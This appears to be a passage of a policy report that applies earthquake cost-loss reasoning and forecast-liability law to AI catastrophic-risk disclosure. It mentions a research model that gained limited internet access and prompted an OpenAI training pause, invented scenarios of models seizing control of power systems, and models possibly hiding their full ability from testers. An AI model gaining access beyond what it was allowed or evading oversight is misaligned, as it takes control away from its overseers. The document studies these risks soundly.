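Van Stiphout and his colleagues assumed that evacuation would cost €500 per person per day, covering closed businesses, lost working hours, food and lodging, and valued each death avoided at €1 million. They estimated that an earthquake like the one that struck would most probably kill 430 people, with a range of 297 to 596. Even on the evening of 5 April, a few hours before the earthquake, the probability was too low to justify evacuation. They concluded that evacuation is "rarely cost-effective" and that future measures should concentrate on the weakest buildings and the poorest soil.

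Assuming, for illustration, that 20,000 people had to leave for a day and that this saved all 430 lives, evacuation would cost €10 million and avoid a loss of €430 million. The break-even probability would then be 2.3 percent. The formula used earlier in this report gives a probability of about 0.07 percent for the first day after the magnitude 4.1 shock of 30 March. At that probability, the expected benefit of evacuation would have been about €15 per person, compared with a cost of €500.

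But a night in the car may cost a family that is used to it less than €15. After the magnitude 3.9 shock late on 5 April, the same calculation gives about €10 per person for the next 24 hours. The old custom of going outdoors for a few hours was also well timed, because about 44 percent of the first day's probability falls within three hours of the shock. The analysis can therefore support the precaution that residents had been taking on their own, even though it does not justify an official evacuation.

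A later study, *Short-term probabilistic earthquake risk assessment considering time-dependent b values* (Gulia, Tormann and colleagues, 2016), reached a different result on evacuation. It found that the proportion of larger shocks had grown before the L'Aquila earthquake, with the $b$ value in the Gutenberg-Richter law falling from 1.0 to 0.66. Allowing for this raised the daily probability to about 0.45 percent just before the earthquake, compared with 0.005 and 0.01 percent in two versions of ETAS. With the higher figure, evacuating people from the weakest buildings passed the test three days before the earthquake.

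That result also depended on a much lower cost, $50 per person per day, with a life valued at $1 million. Gulia and her colleagues calculated it in hindsight and say researchers must first test the method on many other sequences, including ones that led to no large earthquake. Even at 0.45 percent, there was a more than 99 percent chance that nothing would happen that day.

A stronger first earthquake makes evacuation easier to justify. *Communicating Time-Varying Seismic Risk during an Earthquake Sequence* (Herrmann, Zechar and Wiemer, 2016) found that, in a scenario for the Swiss city of Basel, a foreshock of magnitude 5.5 or more would justify evacuating the centre.

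### Cheaper measures

The risk analyst Gordon Woo explains in *Quantitative Protocols for Decision-Making in Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2017) that evacuation is at one end of a long scale of responses to earthquake risk. At the other end are routine safety measures that are justified in any earthquake zone, even when the probability of an earthquake has not risen. In between, an agency can hold a drill, speed up building inspections or limit dangerous industrial work.

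Douglas and Azarbakht (2020), in *Cost–benefit analyses to assess the potential of Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, quote Woo's estimates for Emilia in northern Italy, where destructive earthquakes had struck in May 2012.

| Measure | Cost | Loss avoided | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the stocks from a petrochemical complex | €20,000 | €20 million | 0.1% |
| Restock civil protection supplies | €1,000 | €500,000 | 0.2% |
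| Bring in more soldiers and firefighters | €5,000 | €1 million | 0.5% |

If the same figures had applied in L'Aquila, the weekly probability of 0.11 percent would barely have justified the first measure and would not have justified the other two. The foreshock method's 0.8 percent would have justified all three. In Europe, Douglas and Azarbakht find that measures costing less than 1 percent of the loss they prevent can be worthwhile in the more seismically active parts of the Mediterranean, but rarely further north. Flood and hurricane forecasters can recommend much costlier measures because the event is far more likely to follow their warnings.

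### How Japan's advisories work

On 9 March 2011 an earthquake of magnitude 7.3 struck off Japan's north-eastern coast, and two days later one of magnitude 9.0 struck close by. The government later introduced a national system under which it advises people to take low-cost precautions for a week after a strong offshore earthquake, in case a larger one follows.

One alert system covers the Nankai Trough, an undersea fault zone off south-western Japan that produces earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more every 100 to 200 years. An earthquake of at least magnitude 7.0 inside a mapped zone triggers an advisory, and more serious cases trigger a higher level of alert.

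The Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first Nankai advisory on 8 August 2024. A magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck in the Hyuganada Sea at 4.42 pm that day. The agency announced at 5 pm that it was investigating, called its expert panel together, and issued the advisory at 7.15 pm.

The Japan Meteorological Agency (2024) explained that, worldwide, an earthquake of about magnitude 8 or more follows one of magnitude 7 within a week once in several hundred cases. Government guidelines give the figure as about 0.4 percent, or 1 in 250. The official long-term forecast at the time was a 70 to 80 percent chance in thirty years, or about 1 in 1,000 in an ordinary week, so the probability after a magnitude 7 earthquake was about four times higher than usual.

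Officials asked people to carry on with daily life while checking their preparations. The guidelines suggest checking evacuation routes, emergency bags and furniture fastenings, confirming how to contact family, and sleeping in a safer part of the house. Newsday (2024) reported that Prime Minister Fumio Kishida cancelled a trip to Central Asia and that the fire agency told 707 municipalities to review their plans. The week ended on 15 August without a great earthquake.

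Some seismologists thought that even 0.4 percent was too high for this case. In *Japan’s magnitude 7.1 shock triggers megaquake warning*, Toda, Stein and Sevilgen (2024) point out that earthquakes of about magnitude 7 had struck the same area in 1931, 1961 and 1996, apparently without setting off a larger one. They know of no great Nankai earthquake in 1,400 years that broke the fault as far as the site of the August shock. If the shock had struck the section that broke in the 1940s, they would have supported an even stronger alert. They also note that the extra probability fades gradually and does not drop suddenly after a week. The one-week limit is a practical choice about how long people can stay on their guard.

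Japan has a similar system for the coast of Hokkaido and Sanriku in the north. The agency issued the first advisory there after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake on 8 December 2025. Officials said the chance of a magnitude 8 or larger earthquake in the next week was about 1 percent (AP, 2025), compared with the usual 0.1 percent. Until the advisory ended a week later (Newsday, 2025), they asked residents to sleep in their day clothes with helmets, shoes and bags beside the bed. A second advisory followed a magnitude 7.7 earthquake on 20 April 2026. It covered 182 municipalities and gave the same rise in probability, according to Nippon.com's *Earthquake Advisory* (2026).

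### What people did, and what it cost

Easy precautions prevent losses only if people take them. *令和６年８月の南海トラフ地震臨時情報発表に伴う住民の反応と課題* (Yasumoto, 2026) reports a survey of 9,400 people just after the August 2024 Nankai Trough earthquake advisory, in which 81 percent had heard of it. Of those, only 16 percent had checked their food and water, and 7 percent had checked their furniture. A second survey three months later found that most of the people who acted had already prepared. Among people with unfastened furniture, fewer than 5 percent fastened any.

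Ohtani and Hayashi, in *2024年8月の南海トラフ地震臨時情報の効果*, found that about a quarter of respondents in seven prefectures had done nothing, not even looked for more information. They think the official message was partly to blame, since a request to "recheck" preparations means little to a household that has made none. The Japan Times (2024) reported that the Cabinet Office received answers from 571 of the 707 municipalities, and that more than 60 percent of municipalities said they had been confused about how to respond.

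The advisory came just before the Bon holiday, and Yasumoto found that 36 percent of people with travel plans that week changed or cancelled them. The figure was 38 percent for trips to prefectures inside the danger area and 32 percent for trips elsewhere. Cancelling a trip elsewhere cost hotels money without keeping anyone out of danger, and may have kept some people at home inside the danger area.

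Ohtani and Hayashi also mentioned closed beaches, slowed or cancelled trains and shops that sold out of water. They wrote that researchers still had to establish the losses to tourism. Without that figure, nobody can say whether the advisory as a whole passed the cost-loss test, even though several of the measures it recommended cost almost nothing.

### An advisory followed by no earthquake

If the 1 percent figure for northern Japan is right, about 99 of every 100 advisories there will expire without a great earthquake. One quiet week cannot confirm or refute that figure, as with the Bombay Beach forecast of 2009. The chance that both the August 2024 and December 2025 advisories would expire without a great earthquake was 98.6 percent.

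About 300 advisories in a row would have to pass without a large earthquake to cast serious doubt on the 1 percent figure. Seismologists can test the figure better by checking it against earthquakes worldwide, as Toda and his colleagues checked the Nankai figure against the history of one stretch of fault.

In a genuine false alarm, by contrast, the forecaster says that something will happen and is wrong. Japan's earthquake early warning system detects an earthquake's first faint waves and announces that strong shaking is about to arrive. On 16 October 2026 it warned much of northern and central Japan of a magnitude 9.9 earthquake, according to Xinhua's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026). The real earthquake was a magnitude 6.9 in Russia's Kamchatka, and the strongest shaking in Japan was 1 on a scale that goes up to 7. Japan's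 weather agency cancelled the warning after eight minutes and apologised.

### Do people stop listening?

Even a correct advisory could do harm if people learn to ignore the next one. Ohtani and Hayashi asked people in 2023 how they would respond to various probabilities, and asked again just after the August 2024 advisory. In the second survey, fewer people said they would buy supplies, talk to their families or sleep somewhere safer. But more said they would check their emergency bags, and at low probabilities the share who would do nothing fell by nearly ten percentage points. About three quarters wanted the advisories to continue.

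Yasumoto's survey after the December 2025 advisory is more useful, since intentions are a poor guide to behaviour and it asked the same survey panel what they had actually done.

| Of those in the advisory area who had heard of it | August 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked food and water | 21.3% | 27.7% |
| Checked furniture | 8.6% | 16.1% |

People responded slightly more the second time. This is weak evidence against a rapid loss of trust, because the second advisory covered a different region, where many people had just felt violent shaking. Nationwide, 59 percent of people had heard of the second advisory, compared with 81 percent for the first, but Yasumoto attributes the drop mainly to the agency issuing the second one at two in the morning. The April 2026 advisory allows a better test because it covered the same coast as the one in December.

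If advisories do wear people out, the cost-loss rule should count that fatigue as part of $C$. An agency would then raise its threshold a little, but it would have no reason to claim more certainty than it has.

### Graded measures for AI

An AI developer can also choose among measures of different strength. In the invented example below, releasing a model that can seize control of power systems would cause $2 billion of damage on average if nobody took precautions. Each measure replaces the one above it.

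| Measure (all figures invented) | Cost | Loss avoided | Break-even against doing nothing | Break-even against the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn power companies before release | $1 million | $200 million | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Give access only to vetted customers at first | $20 million | $1 billion | 2% | 2.4% |
| Delay the release by six months | $150 million | $1.5 billion | 10% | 26% |

At a probability of 5 percent, restricting access is the best choice, with an average net saving of $30 million. At 12 percent, a delay passes the simple test of being better than doing nothing, but its average net saving is $30 million, compared with $100 million for restricting access. A delay is worth its extra cost only above 26 percent. Anyone who compares each measure only with doing nothing will tend to choose one that is too severe.

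Developers can make this kind of choice in advance by setting capability thresholds, which specify the safeguards required at each level of ability. Because tests are imprecise, the safeguards should start below the dangerous level, and the cost-loss rule helps determine how far below. In Anthropic's trial on biological weapons, the threshold was a score of 70 percent, and Claude Opus 4 scored 63, plus or minus 13 points. If those 13 points were a 95 percent margin, the chance that the true score exceeded the threshold was about 15 percent. Stricter safeguards would then have been worthwhile if they cost less than 15 percent of the loss they would prevent. If they cost only 1 percent of that loss, they should start at a score of about 55.

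The true gap should probably be wider, because it also has to cover any improvement before the next round of tests and the possibility that testers have failed to draw out the model's full ability.

### OpenAI's pauses

Twice in 2026, OpenAI took the stronger measure of pausing training. According to Axios, it announced on 18 August a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI described the second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

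The extra danger behind an earthquake advisory fades while people wait, but a paused model stays just as capable. A training pause is therefore worthwhile only if staff use it to learn something or to improve their safeguards. OpenAI resumed frontier training without live internet access, and it now has a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

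OpenAI paused in September after an incident, so it did not need a forecast to justify the pause. The new controls could make it easier to act on a forecast next time. If a company can quickly stop a single job without halting everything else, stopping is less disruptive, and a lower probability of harm is enough to justify it.

### When the numbers give out

The cost-loss rule depends on a probability and a loss, and either may be very uncertain. Woo thinks estimates of $p$ and of $L/C$ during an earthquake crisis may each be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If those are independent 90 percent ranges, the ratio of benefit to cost is uncertain by a factor of about 26. A measure whose estimated benefit is twice its cost then has about a 64 percent chance of being worthwhile, and one whose estimated benefit is ten times its cost has about an 88 percent chance. Woo therefore proposes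 sorting measures into bands by this ratio, so that officials can treat a borderline case differently from a clear one.

The rule fails if the possible loss $L$ is infinite. The break-even probability is then zero, so any chance of disaster justifies any expense. The rule also cannot rank the options, because each leaves some chance of disaster. For example, a developer that halts its work may leave the lead to a less careful competitor. A better comparison is how much each option lowers the total probability of disaster, and at what cost.

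A very large but finite loss causes a similar problem. For a hypothetical loss of $10 trillion with a probability of one in a million, the rule would justify spending up to $10 million on prevention. If the probability is wrong by a factor of 100, the right figure could be $100,000 or $1 billion, and no one can determine which from past events.

Precautionary rules do not require a precise probability. Under a strict version, a developer may not release a model until it has shown that the model cannot cause a catastrophe. This protects people against a danger that nobody can quantify, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the rule could block release indefinitely, since nobody can prove that a capable model is harmless under all conditions. The same reasoning can also rule out withholding a model, if withholding one that finds software flaws would leave hospitals open to attack.

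A milder version seems more defensible. When a precaution imposes little burden and is easy to reverse, and the harm would be permanent, a developer can reasonably act on the upper end of the credible range of probabilities. When the precaution would itself do serious damage, the developer should rely more on the central estimate. Japan applies much the same logic in its advisories when it asks millions of people to check their emergency bags but does not ask them to leave home.

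### Who should decide?

The cost-loss rule requires a value judgment as well as scientific estimates. A seismologist can estimate the probability of an earthquake, and an engineer can estimate how many people would die, but neither has special authority to say whether society should spend €1 million or €5 million to avoid one death. Zechar and his colleagues call this figure controversial but unavoidable, and write that decision-makers should set it.

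That supports the recommendation of Jordan's commission that scientists estimate the hazard and authorities choose the response. Marzocchi and Woo (2007) add that officials should fix the rules in quiet times, when others can examine them, which also takes pressure off scientists during an emergency. Japan's agency could issue its advisory at two in the morning partly because the criteria for issuing it already existed. But fixed rules are rigid, and the same kind of rule led to the August 2024 advisory, which Toda and his colleagues thought poorly suited to that part of the fault.

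People differ in how much risk they accept, and authorities can leave some decisions to them. Woo prefers to inform and encourage people when the probability is low, and to compel them only when the danger is nearly certain. A family in L'Aquila, for example, could decide for itself whether to sleep in the car, as long as officials were honest about the danger.

People who live near a power station cannot opt out of an AI release in the same way. The developer estimates the probability, chooses the response and pays for it, but much of the loss would fall on others. In the invented example, a probability of 2.4 percent is enough to justify restricting access, rather than only warning power companies, for society as a whole. A developer that expected to bear only a tenth of the damage would not restrict access until the probability reached about 24 percent. A public authority is therefore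 better placed to set the thresholds, with independent evaluators checking the developer's probabilities. The developer should remain free to act sooner, because it will usually be the first to see signs of danger.

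## Legal consequences of warning, reassuring and staying silent

An AI developer that thinks a dangerous ability might appear can warn people, reassure them or say nothing, and each choice carries its own legal risk. In Italy, only one conviction over the advice given before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake survived the appeals, and it was for reassuring the public. American law strongly protects federal forecasters whichever they choose, but that protection does not cover private companies.

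### Why federal forecasters are hard to sue

For most of American history, people could not sue the federal government when its employees were careless. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allowed such suits, with exceptions. One exception covers "discretionary functions", which are choices that involve policy, such as how much to spend on a service, even when officials choose badly.

The leading case on forecasts is the First Circuit's *Brown v. United States* (1986). On 21 November 1980 two lobster boats, the *Sea Fever* and the *Fairwind*, left Hyannis, Massachusetts, after the National Weather Service forecast good weather. By the time the Weather Service issued a gale warning the next morning, the boats were already in the gale and could not turn back because of the wind's direction. The *Sea Fever* met winds of more than 70 knots and waves of 30 to 40 feet. Three men died when the *Fairwind*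 sank, and the sea swept a fourth off the *Sea Fever*.

The dead men's representatives blamed a damaged weather buoy. Its wind readings had become erratic in September, so a government centre stopped passing them to forecasters. The trial judge found that officials should have repaired or replaced the buoy, and that accurate readings would have led to a warning in time for the boats to get home.

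The appeal judges doubted parts of this account, but they ruled for the government even assuming that officials had been careless. Congress had let the agencies decide how much to invest in forecasting. If a court could order one more buoy, it could also order better computers or more staff. The judges also worried that an agency liable for inadequate service might offer none, since an official who could afford only one buoy where three were needed would be legally safer placing none.

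The judges in the fishermen's case had to distinguish *Indian Towing*, a 1955 Supreme Court case in which the Coast Guard had let a lighthouse go dark while an official list still advertised it. The Court held that the Coast Guard had to take due care once it had led sailors to rely on the light. Listing the dark lighthouse amounted to a false statement of present fact. The fishermen, by contrast, had not been told that the buoy was supplying wind data, and they had relied on a forecast, which the judges called "a classic example of a prediction of indeterminate reliability". The judges added that the government had not created the weather.

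The same distinction applies to statements about AI. "The model failed this test" is true or false when the developer says it, like the entry in the list of lighthouses, while "There is a 5 percent chance that the next model will pass" is a forecast.

The Eleventh Circuit, which hears appeals from Florida, Georgia and Alabama, later followed *Brown*. It included "the dangers of over warning" among the policy concerns that forecasters may weigh, so the exception can also protect a decision not to warn. The Justice Department's brief in *United States Aviation Underwriters, Inc. v. United States* cites a case in which the exception barred a claim even though the Weather Service had issued no warning of riptides.

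The Federal Tort Claims Act also bars claims that arise out of misrepresentation. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), the Supreme Court held that this exception covers careless misstatements as well as deliberate ones. Courts have applied it mostly to financial losses, so it is a less certain defence when a false reassurance leads to deaths. The judges in *Brown* did not rely on it.

Because of this protection, the fishermen's families received nothing, and they would have received nothing even if everyone had agreed that the government was careless. But the protection also lets the Weather Service publish forecasts several times a day, knowing that many will be wrong.

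### Why AI developers lack that protection

Both exceptions preserve part of the government's old immunity from lawsuits. A private company never had that immunity, so people it has harmed can sue it under ordinary negligence or consumer law. They still have to prove that the company was at fault and that its conduct caused the harm. In L'Aquila, causation was often the hardest to prove.

Courts would also have little reason to extend the reasoning in *Brown* to AI developers. Unlike the Weather Service, a developer creates the hazard it describes. It decides how much to spend on testing and keeps the money it saves, whereas Congress sets the Weather Service's budget and answers to voters for it.

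A federal agency that published probabilities for dangerous AI abilities would probably have much the same legal protection as the Weather Service, as long as it did not misstate facts such as test results. A private evaluator such as METR would not have that protection, even if it published the same figures.

### California and New York

California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. The law covers developers of models that take more than $10^{26}$ calculations to train, and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

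These large developers must publish a framework that describes their capability thresholds and safeguards, and must explain any material change to it within 30 days. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security information, but must describe and justify what they removed.

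They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company. These summaries are confidential, so state officials may learn that an unreleased model is dangerous long before the public does.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make or release a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading human control. The definition doesn't specify how probable a danger must be to count as foreseeable or material. A developer could argue that a sudden capability gain was neither, because nobody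 can reliably forecast one. The law also doesn't require developers to quantify any risk.

SB 53 also forbids developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. If a model failed in all 20 attempts to seize control of the replica power system, its developer might sincerely announce that it could not do so. A court could still find that claim unreasonable, because the results are consistent with a success rate of up to 14 percent. The developer would be much safer reporting the 20 failures together with that limit.

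The ban covers exaggerated warnings as well as false reassurances, and a company can break it even if nobody is hurt. For example, a company could break it by inventing a danger to make its product seem more powerful. In principle, this answers one complaint about the L'Aquila prosecution, that only reassurances followed by disaster reach a criminal court, but officials will probably still examine a company's statements most closely after something has gone wrong.

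The penalties are modest. Only the state's attorney general can seek them, and the maximum is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller frontier developers, but the law sets no penalty for these companies. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill added the good-faith exception and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million.

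SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage these dangers. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. An employee in Del Pinto's position would have a protected way to dispute a reassurance, though this part of the law does not mention speaking to the press.

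New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the amended version, repeats California's ban and good-faith exception almost word for word. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. It gives private citizens no new right to sue but leaves their rights under other laws intact.

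The RAISE Act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The office probably would not need new legislation to require developers to publish probabilities.

### The European Union requires forecasts

European rules come closer to earthquake practice. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it define tiers of risk, which may correspond to capability thresholds, and must estimate when they reasonably expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached.

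Signatories may give these estimates as time ranges or probability distributions, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. They may also draw on surveys and on forecasts they have made with other developers. A company could meet the requirement with a range such as "between March and December 2027". This is less informative than a probability for each quarter, but specific enough to check.

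The public may never see the estimates. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework that contains them, within five business days of approving it. They need to publish only a summary, without sensitive commercial information, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. If a developer removes its forecast from the public version, outsiders can't judge how well calibrated the forecast is.

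The code requires a review at least once a year after a model's release, and sooner if the developer has reason to think that its framework no longer works or that its models' abilities have changed materially. Under the code, officials will also treat information about future developments as subject to change, so a developer can revise a date without appearing to break a promise.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission was due to start enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026.

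| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of future abilities | Not required | Not required | Required, for the AI Office |
| Risk assessment at release | Published summary | Published summary | Published summary where necessary |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Both American states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

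### What a company may tell investors

In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour for companies that sell shares, which protects them from lawsuits over honest projections that they then miss. Under the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, investors cannot win a private suit over a projection if the company labelled it as one and added "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could go wrong. They also lose if they cannot prove that the speaker actually knew the projection was false or misleading.

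The safe harbour is open only to companies that already file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and it expressly excludes initial public offerings. The usual explanation is that a newcomer has a strong motive to exaggerate its prospects and no public record against which investors can check its projections. The law professor Amanda Rose told the SEC that the exclusion nevertheless harms investors, because it leads management to withhold nearly all public projections in such offerings.

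Anthropic was preparing its own offering in the autumn of 2026, so the safe harbour did not cover its statements connected with the sale. Even for an established company, it might not protect a forecast of a dangerous ability. The safe harbour covers financial projections, management's plans for its products, and the assumptions behind them. An estimate of a 5 percent chance that a model could attack a power grid does not clearly fit any of these categories. The safe harbour also imposes no duty to update a projection, but a hazard statement is useful only if someone keeps it current.

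Newcomers can turn to an older, judge-made doctrine called "bespeaks caution". Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a law firm's guide, explains that both private and public companies can use it. The doctrine generally requires sufficient cautionary language and no intent to deceive, so a lawyer has good reason to add warnings and little reason to delete any. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that the company's filing mentions a possible "existential risk to humanity".

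A company that publishes a long list of warnings can still be liable to investors. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can recover losses caused by a misleading registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A warning can itself mislead if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court revived part of a suit against Google's parent company, Alphabet, on this ground. Investors alleged that its filings had presented security failures as a future risk after it had already discovered one. This kind of liability may be one reason Anthropic's filings became more specific, within two weeks, about its faster research.

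The rules on silence are looser. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue over silence under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule only if it makes another statement misleading. A registration statement must still include every material fact that the law requires. *SEC's Atkins Floats Litigation 'Safe Harbor' For Public Cos* (Corso, 2026) reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, suggested protecting listed companies that fail to report how highly publicised events affect their business. If that protection covered a well-known advance in AI, companies would face even less legal risk for staying silent about its effects on them.

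Securities law compensates investors, whereas SB 53 expressly excludes a fall in the value of shares from its definition of property damage. A filing that is adequate for shareholders can therefore be of little use to people who live near a power station.

### Lawsuits and investigations in 2026

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after a similar suit by Florida in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

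These suits allege false reassurance, but they do not concern sudden gains in ability. They depend largely on what ChatGPT already did and what OpenAI said about it, so the lighthouse case is a better comparison than the weather forecast.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. A subpoena demands evidence and does not mean that the FTC has found a violation. Anthropic said that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its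 models' design.

The FTC is using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, which does not depend on any AI statute. If a company promises a safeguard and does not provide it, the FTC may treat the promise as deceptive.

Chatbot subscribers filed another suit, this one over warnings, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, according to the Associated Press. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors when they publicly supported slowing AI development. Before the suit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

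Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, but it allows them to hold the same opinion and express it in public. Subscribers who sue AI developers over a slowdown therefore have to prove that the developers agreed to it, not just that they made similar speeches. A developer that publishes its own estimate of a hazard runs much less legal risk than one that promises its rivals that it will slow down if they do. But even a weak suit is expensive to defend, so company lawyers may discourage executives from discussing a slowdown at all.

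The suit also makes joint forecasting harder. The EU code lets developers use joint estimates, but American lawyers may worry that such an estimate reveals when each company expects to finish its next model. *AI & Antitrust*, published by the US Chamber of Commerce in November, reports that most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance could clarify, for example, whether an independent body may collect confidential forecasts from several developers and publish only the combined result.

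### The White House accord

President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?*

On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

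An auditor could test whether a company's stated probabilities match its internal evidence, much as METR compared Anthropic's public and private estimates. But hiring an auditor does not by itself inform the public.

Voluntary commitments can have legal force once a company advertises them. If a developer falsely told Californians that an independent auditor had checked its protections against catastrophic risk, it could violate SB 53's ban on false statements about how it manages that risk, even though it was never obliged to hire an auditor.

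### Candour, silence or vague warnings?

| Speaker | Warning that proves unnecessary | Reassurance that proves false | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal forecaster | Protected | Protected if it is a forecast, less surely if it misstates a present fact | Protected |
| Large AI developer under SB 53 | Lawful if honest and reasonable | Up to $1 million unless honest and reasonable | Lawful unless the act requires a report |
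| AI developer selling shares | Usually helps its defence | Investors may sue | Investors may sue if it makes other statements misleading or omits required facts |

Reassurances such as "our model cannot do this" rightly carry the most legal risk for a private developer. The law gives developers much less reason to state a probability. If a company publishes a 5 percent chance of a dangerous ability, releases the model and someone is hurt, the victim's lawyer will ask why it went ahead. The company could answer that publishing the figure shows good faith, but it would have attracted less attention by writing that it "could not rule out" the ability. American rules mostly encourage such vague warnings, which protect the company but help almost nobody decide what to do.

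Complete silence is harder for large developers, because California requires them to publish summaries of their risk assessments. In the discussion of the online explainer *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one participant argued that penalizing false statements is beneficial as long as companies must also say something detailed about catastrophic risk, which the participant thought the law probably requires. Another replied that companies already had reasons to avoid the subject.

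The law requires companies to produce a document, but a summary that rates a risk as "very low" may be enough to comply, and that rating is hard to prove false. The penalty alone is also too small to deter a developer. In the earlier hypothetical example, delaying a release for six months cost $150 million, so a $1 million fine would do little to stop a developer that wanted to avoid the delay. Investor lawsuits, consumer cases and reputational damage are stronger deterrents.

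The EU code encourages developers to be more candid, but mainly with officials. A developer can give the AI Office an honest forecast without alarming customers or helping competitors. Officials can then prepare, but a hospital or a power company depends on them to pass on what it needs to know.

Lawmakers could improve these incentives by requiring every large developer to publish a dated probability for the same defined events, so that no company would look unusually dangerous just because it had given a number. They could also protect developers from liability for honest and reasonable forecasts, but not for false test results or careless release decisions.

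## How to word a hazard statement so that it is understood

People often take a probability to mean something its author did not intend, so a developer could publish every probability that a law required and still mislead its readers. Psychologists and seismologists have tested many wordings on readers, and their results can help anyone writing a hazard statement, which is a published, dated and regularly updated statement of the probability of a defined dangerous event.

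Almost any AI company might write, "We have seen no evidence that our models endanger the power grid." That sentence would be true whether testers had watched a model fail a thousand times to disrupt the grid or nobody had tested it at all. It also doesn't specify an event, a period or a probability.

### An event that a test can settle

A hazard statement should define the event clearly enough that people who disagree about AI can agree afterwards on whether it happened. The invented control-system test, with its pass mark of eight successes in ten attempts, meets this standard. The statement should also specify which models count, including unreleased ones, and which tools the testers give them. Someone needs to commit to running the test on a schedule, because a developer that stops testing will never record a pass.

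A test score means little to most readers, so the statement needs a sentence about severity, such as "a model that passes could help an attacker cut off a city's power for a day." Earthquake forecasters convey severity by giving a separate probability for each range of magnitude. Someone forecasting AI capabilities could likewise give one probability for a model that needs an expert's help and another for a model that works alone.

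*Long-term communication of aftershock forecasts* reports on workshops that Wein, McBride and colleagues held in New Zealand in 2016, six years into a long series of earthquakes around Christchurch. They concluded that forecasts would be more useful if they described likely impacts and gave advice on preparing. Only 21 people took part, just three of them as ordinary residents, so the conclusion is a reasonable suggestion more than a firm result.

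Research on AI messages also favours concrete harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI risks on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and those about human extinction had the least in every demographic group. But the researchers wanted to build public demand for regulation, and a message can move people without helping them understand a probability. A forecaster who chose events for their emotional pull would also leave out serious dangers that are hard to picture.

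A hazard statement that includes the details of a successful attack could help attackers a great deal. The probability gives them little help, especially if the model is unreleased. A forecaster can publish the probability, the kind of system and the pass mark, and send the technical details only to power companies. If a public model turns out to have the ability, the developer should restrict access before anyone announces it. The delay should have a fixed limit, or it could become an excuse for withholding the warning.

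### Why numbers work better than words

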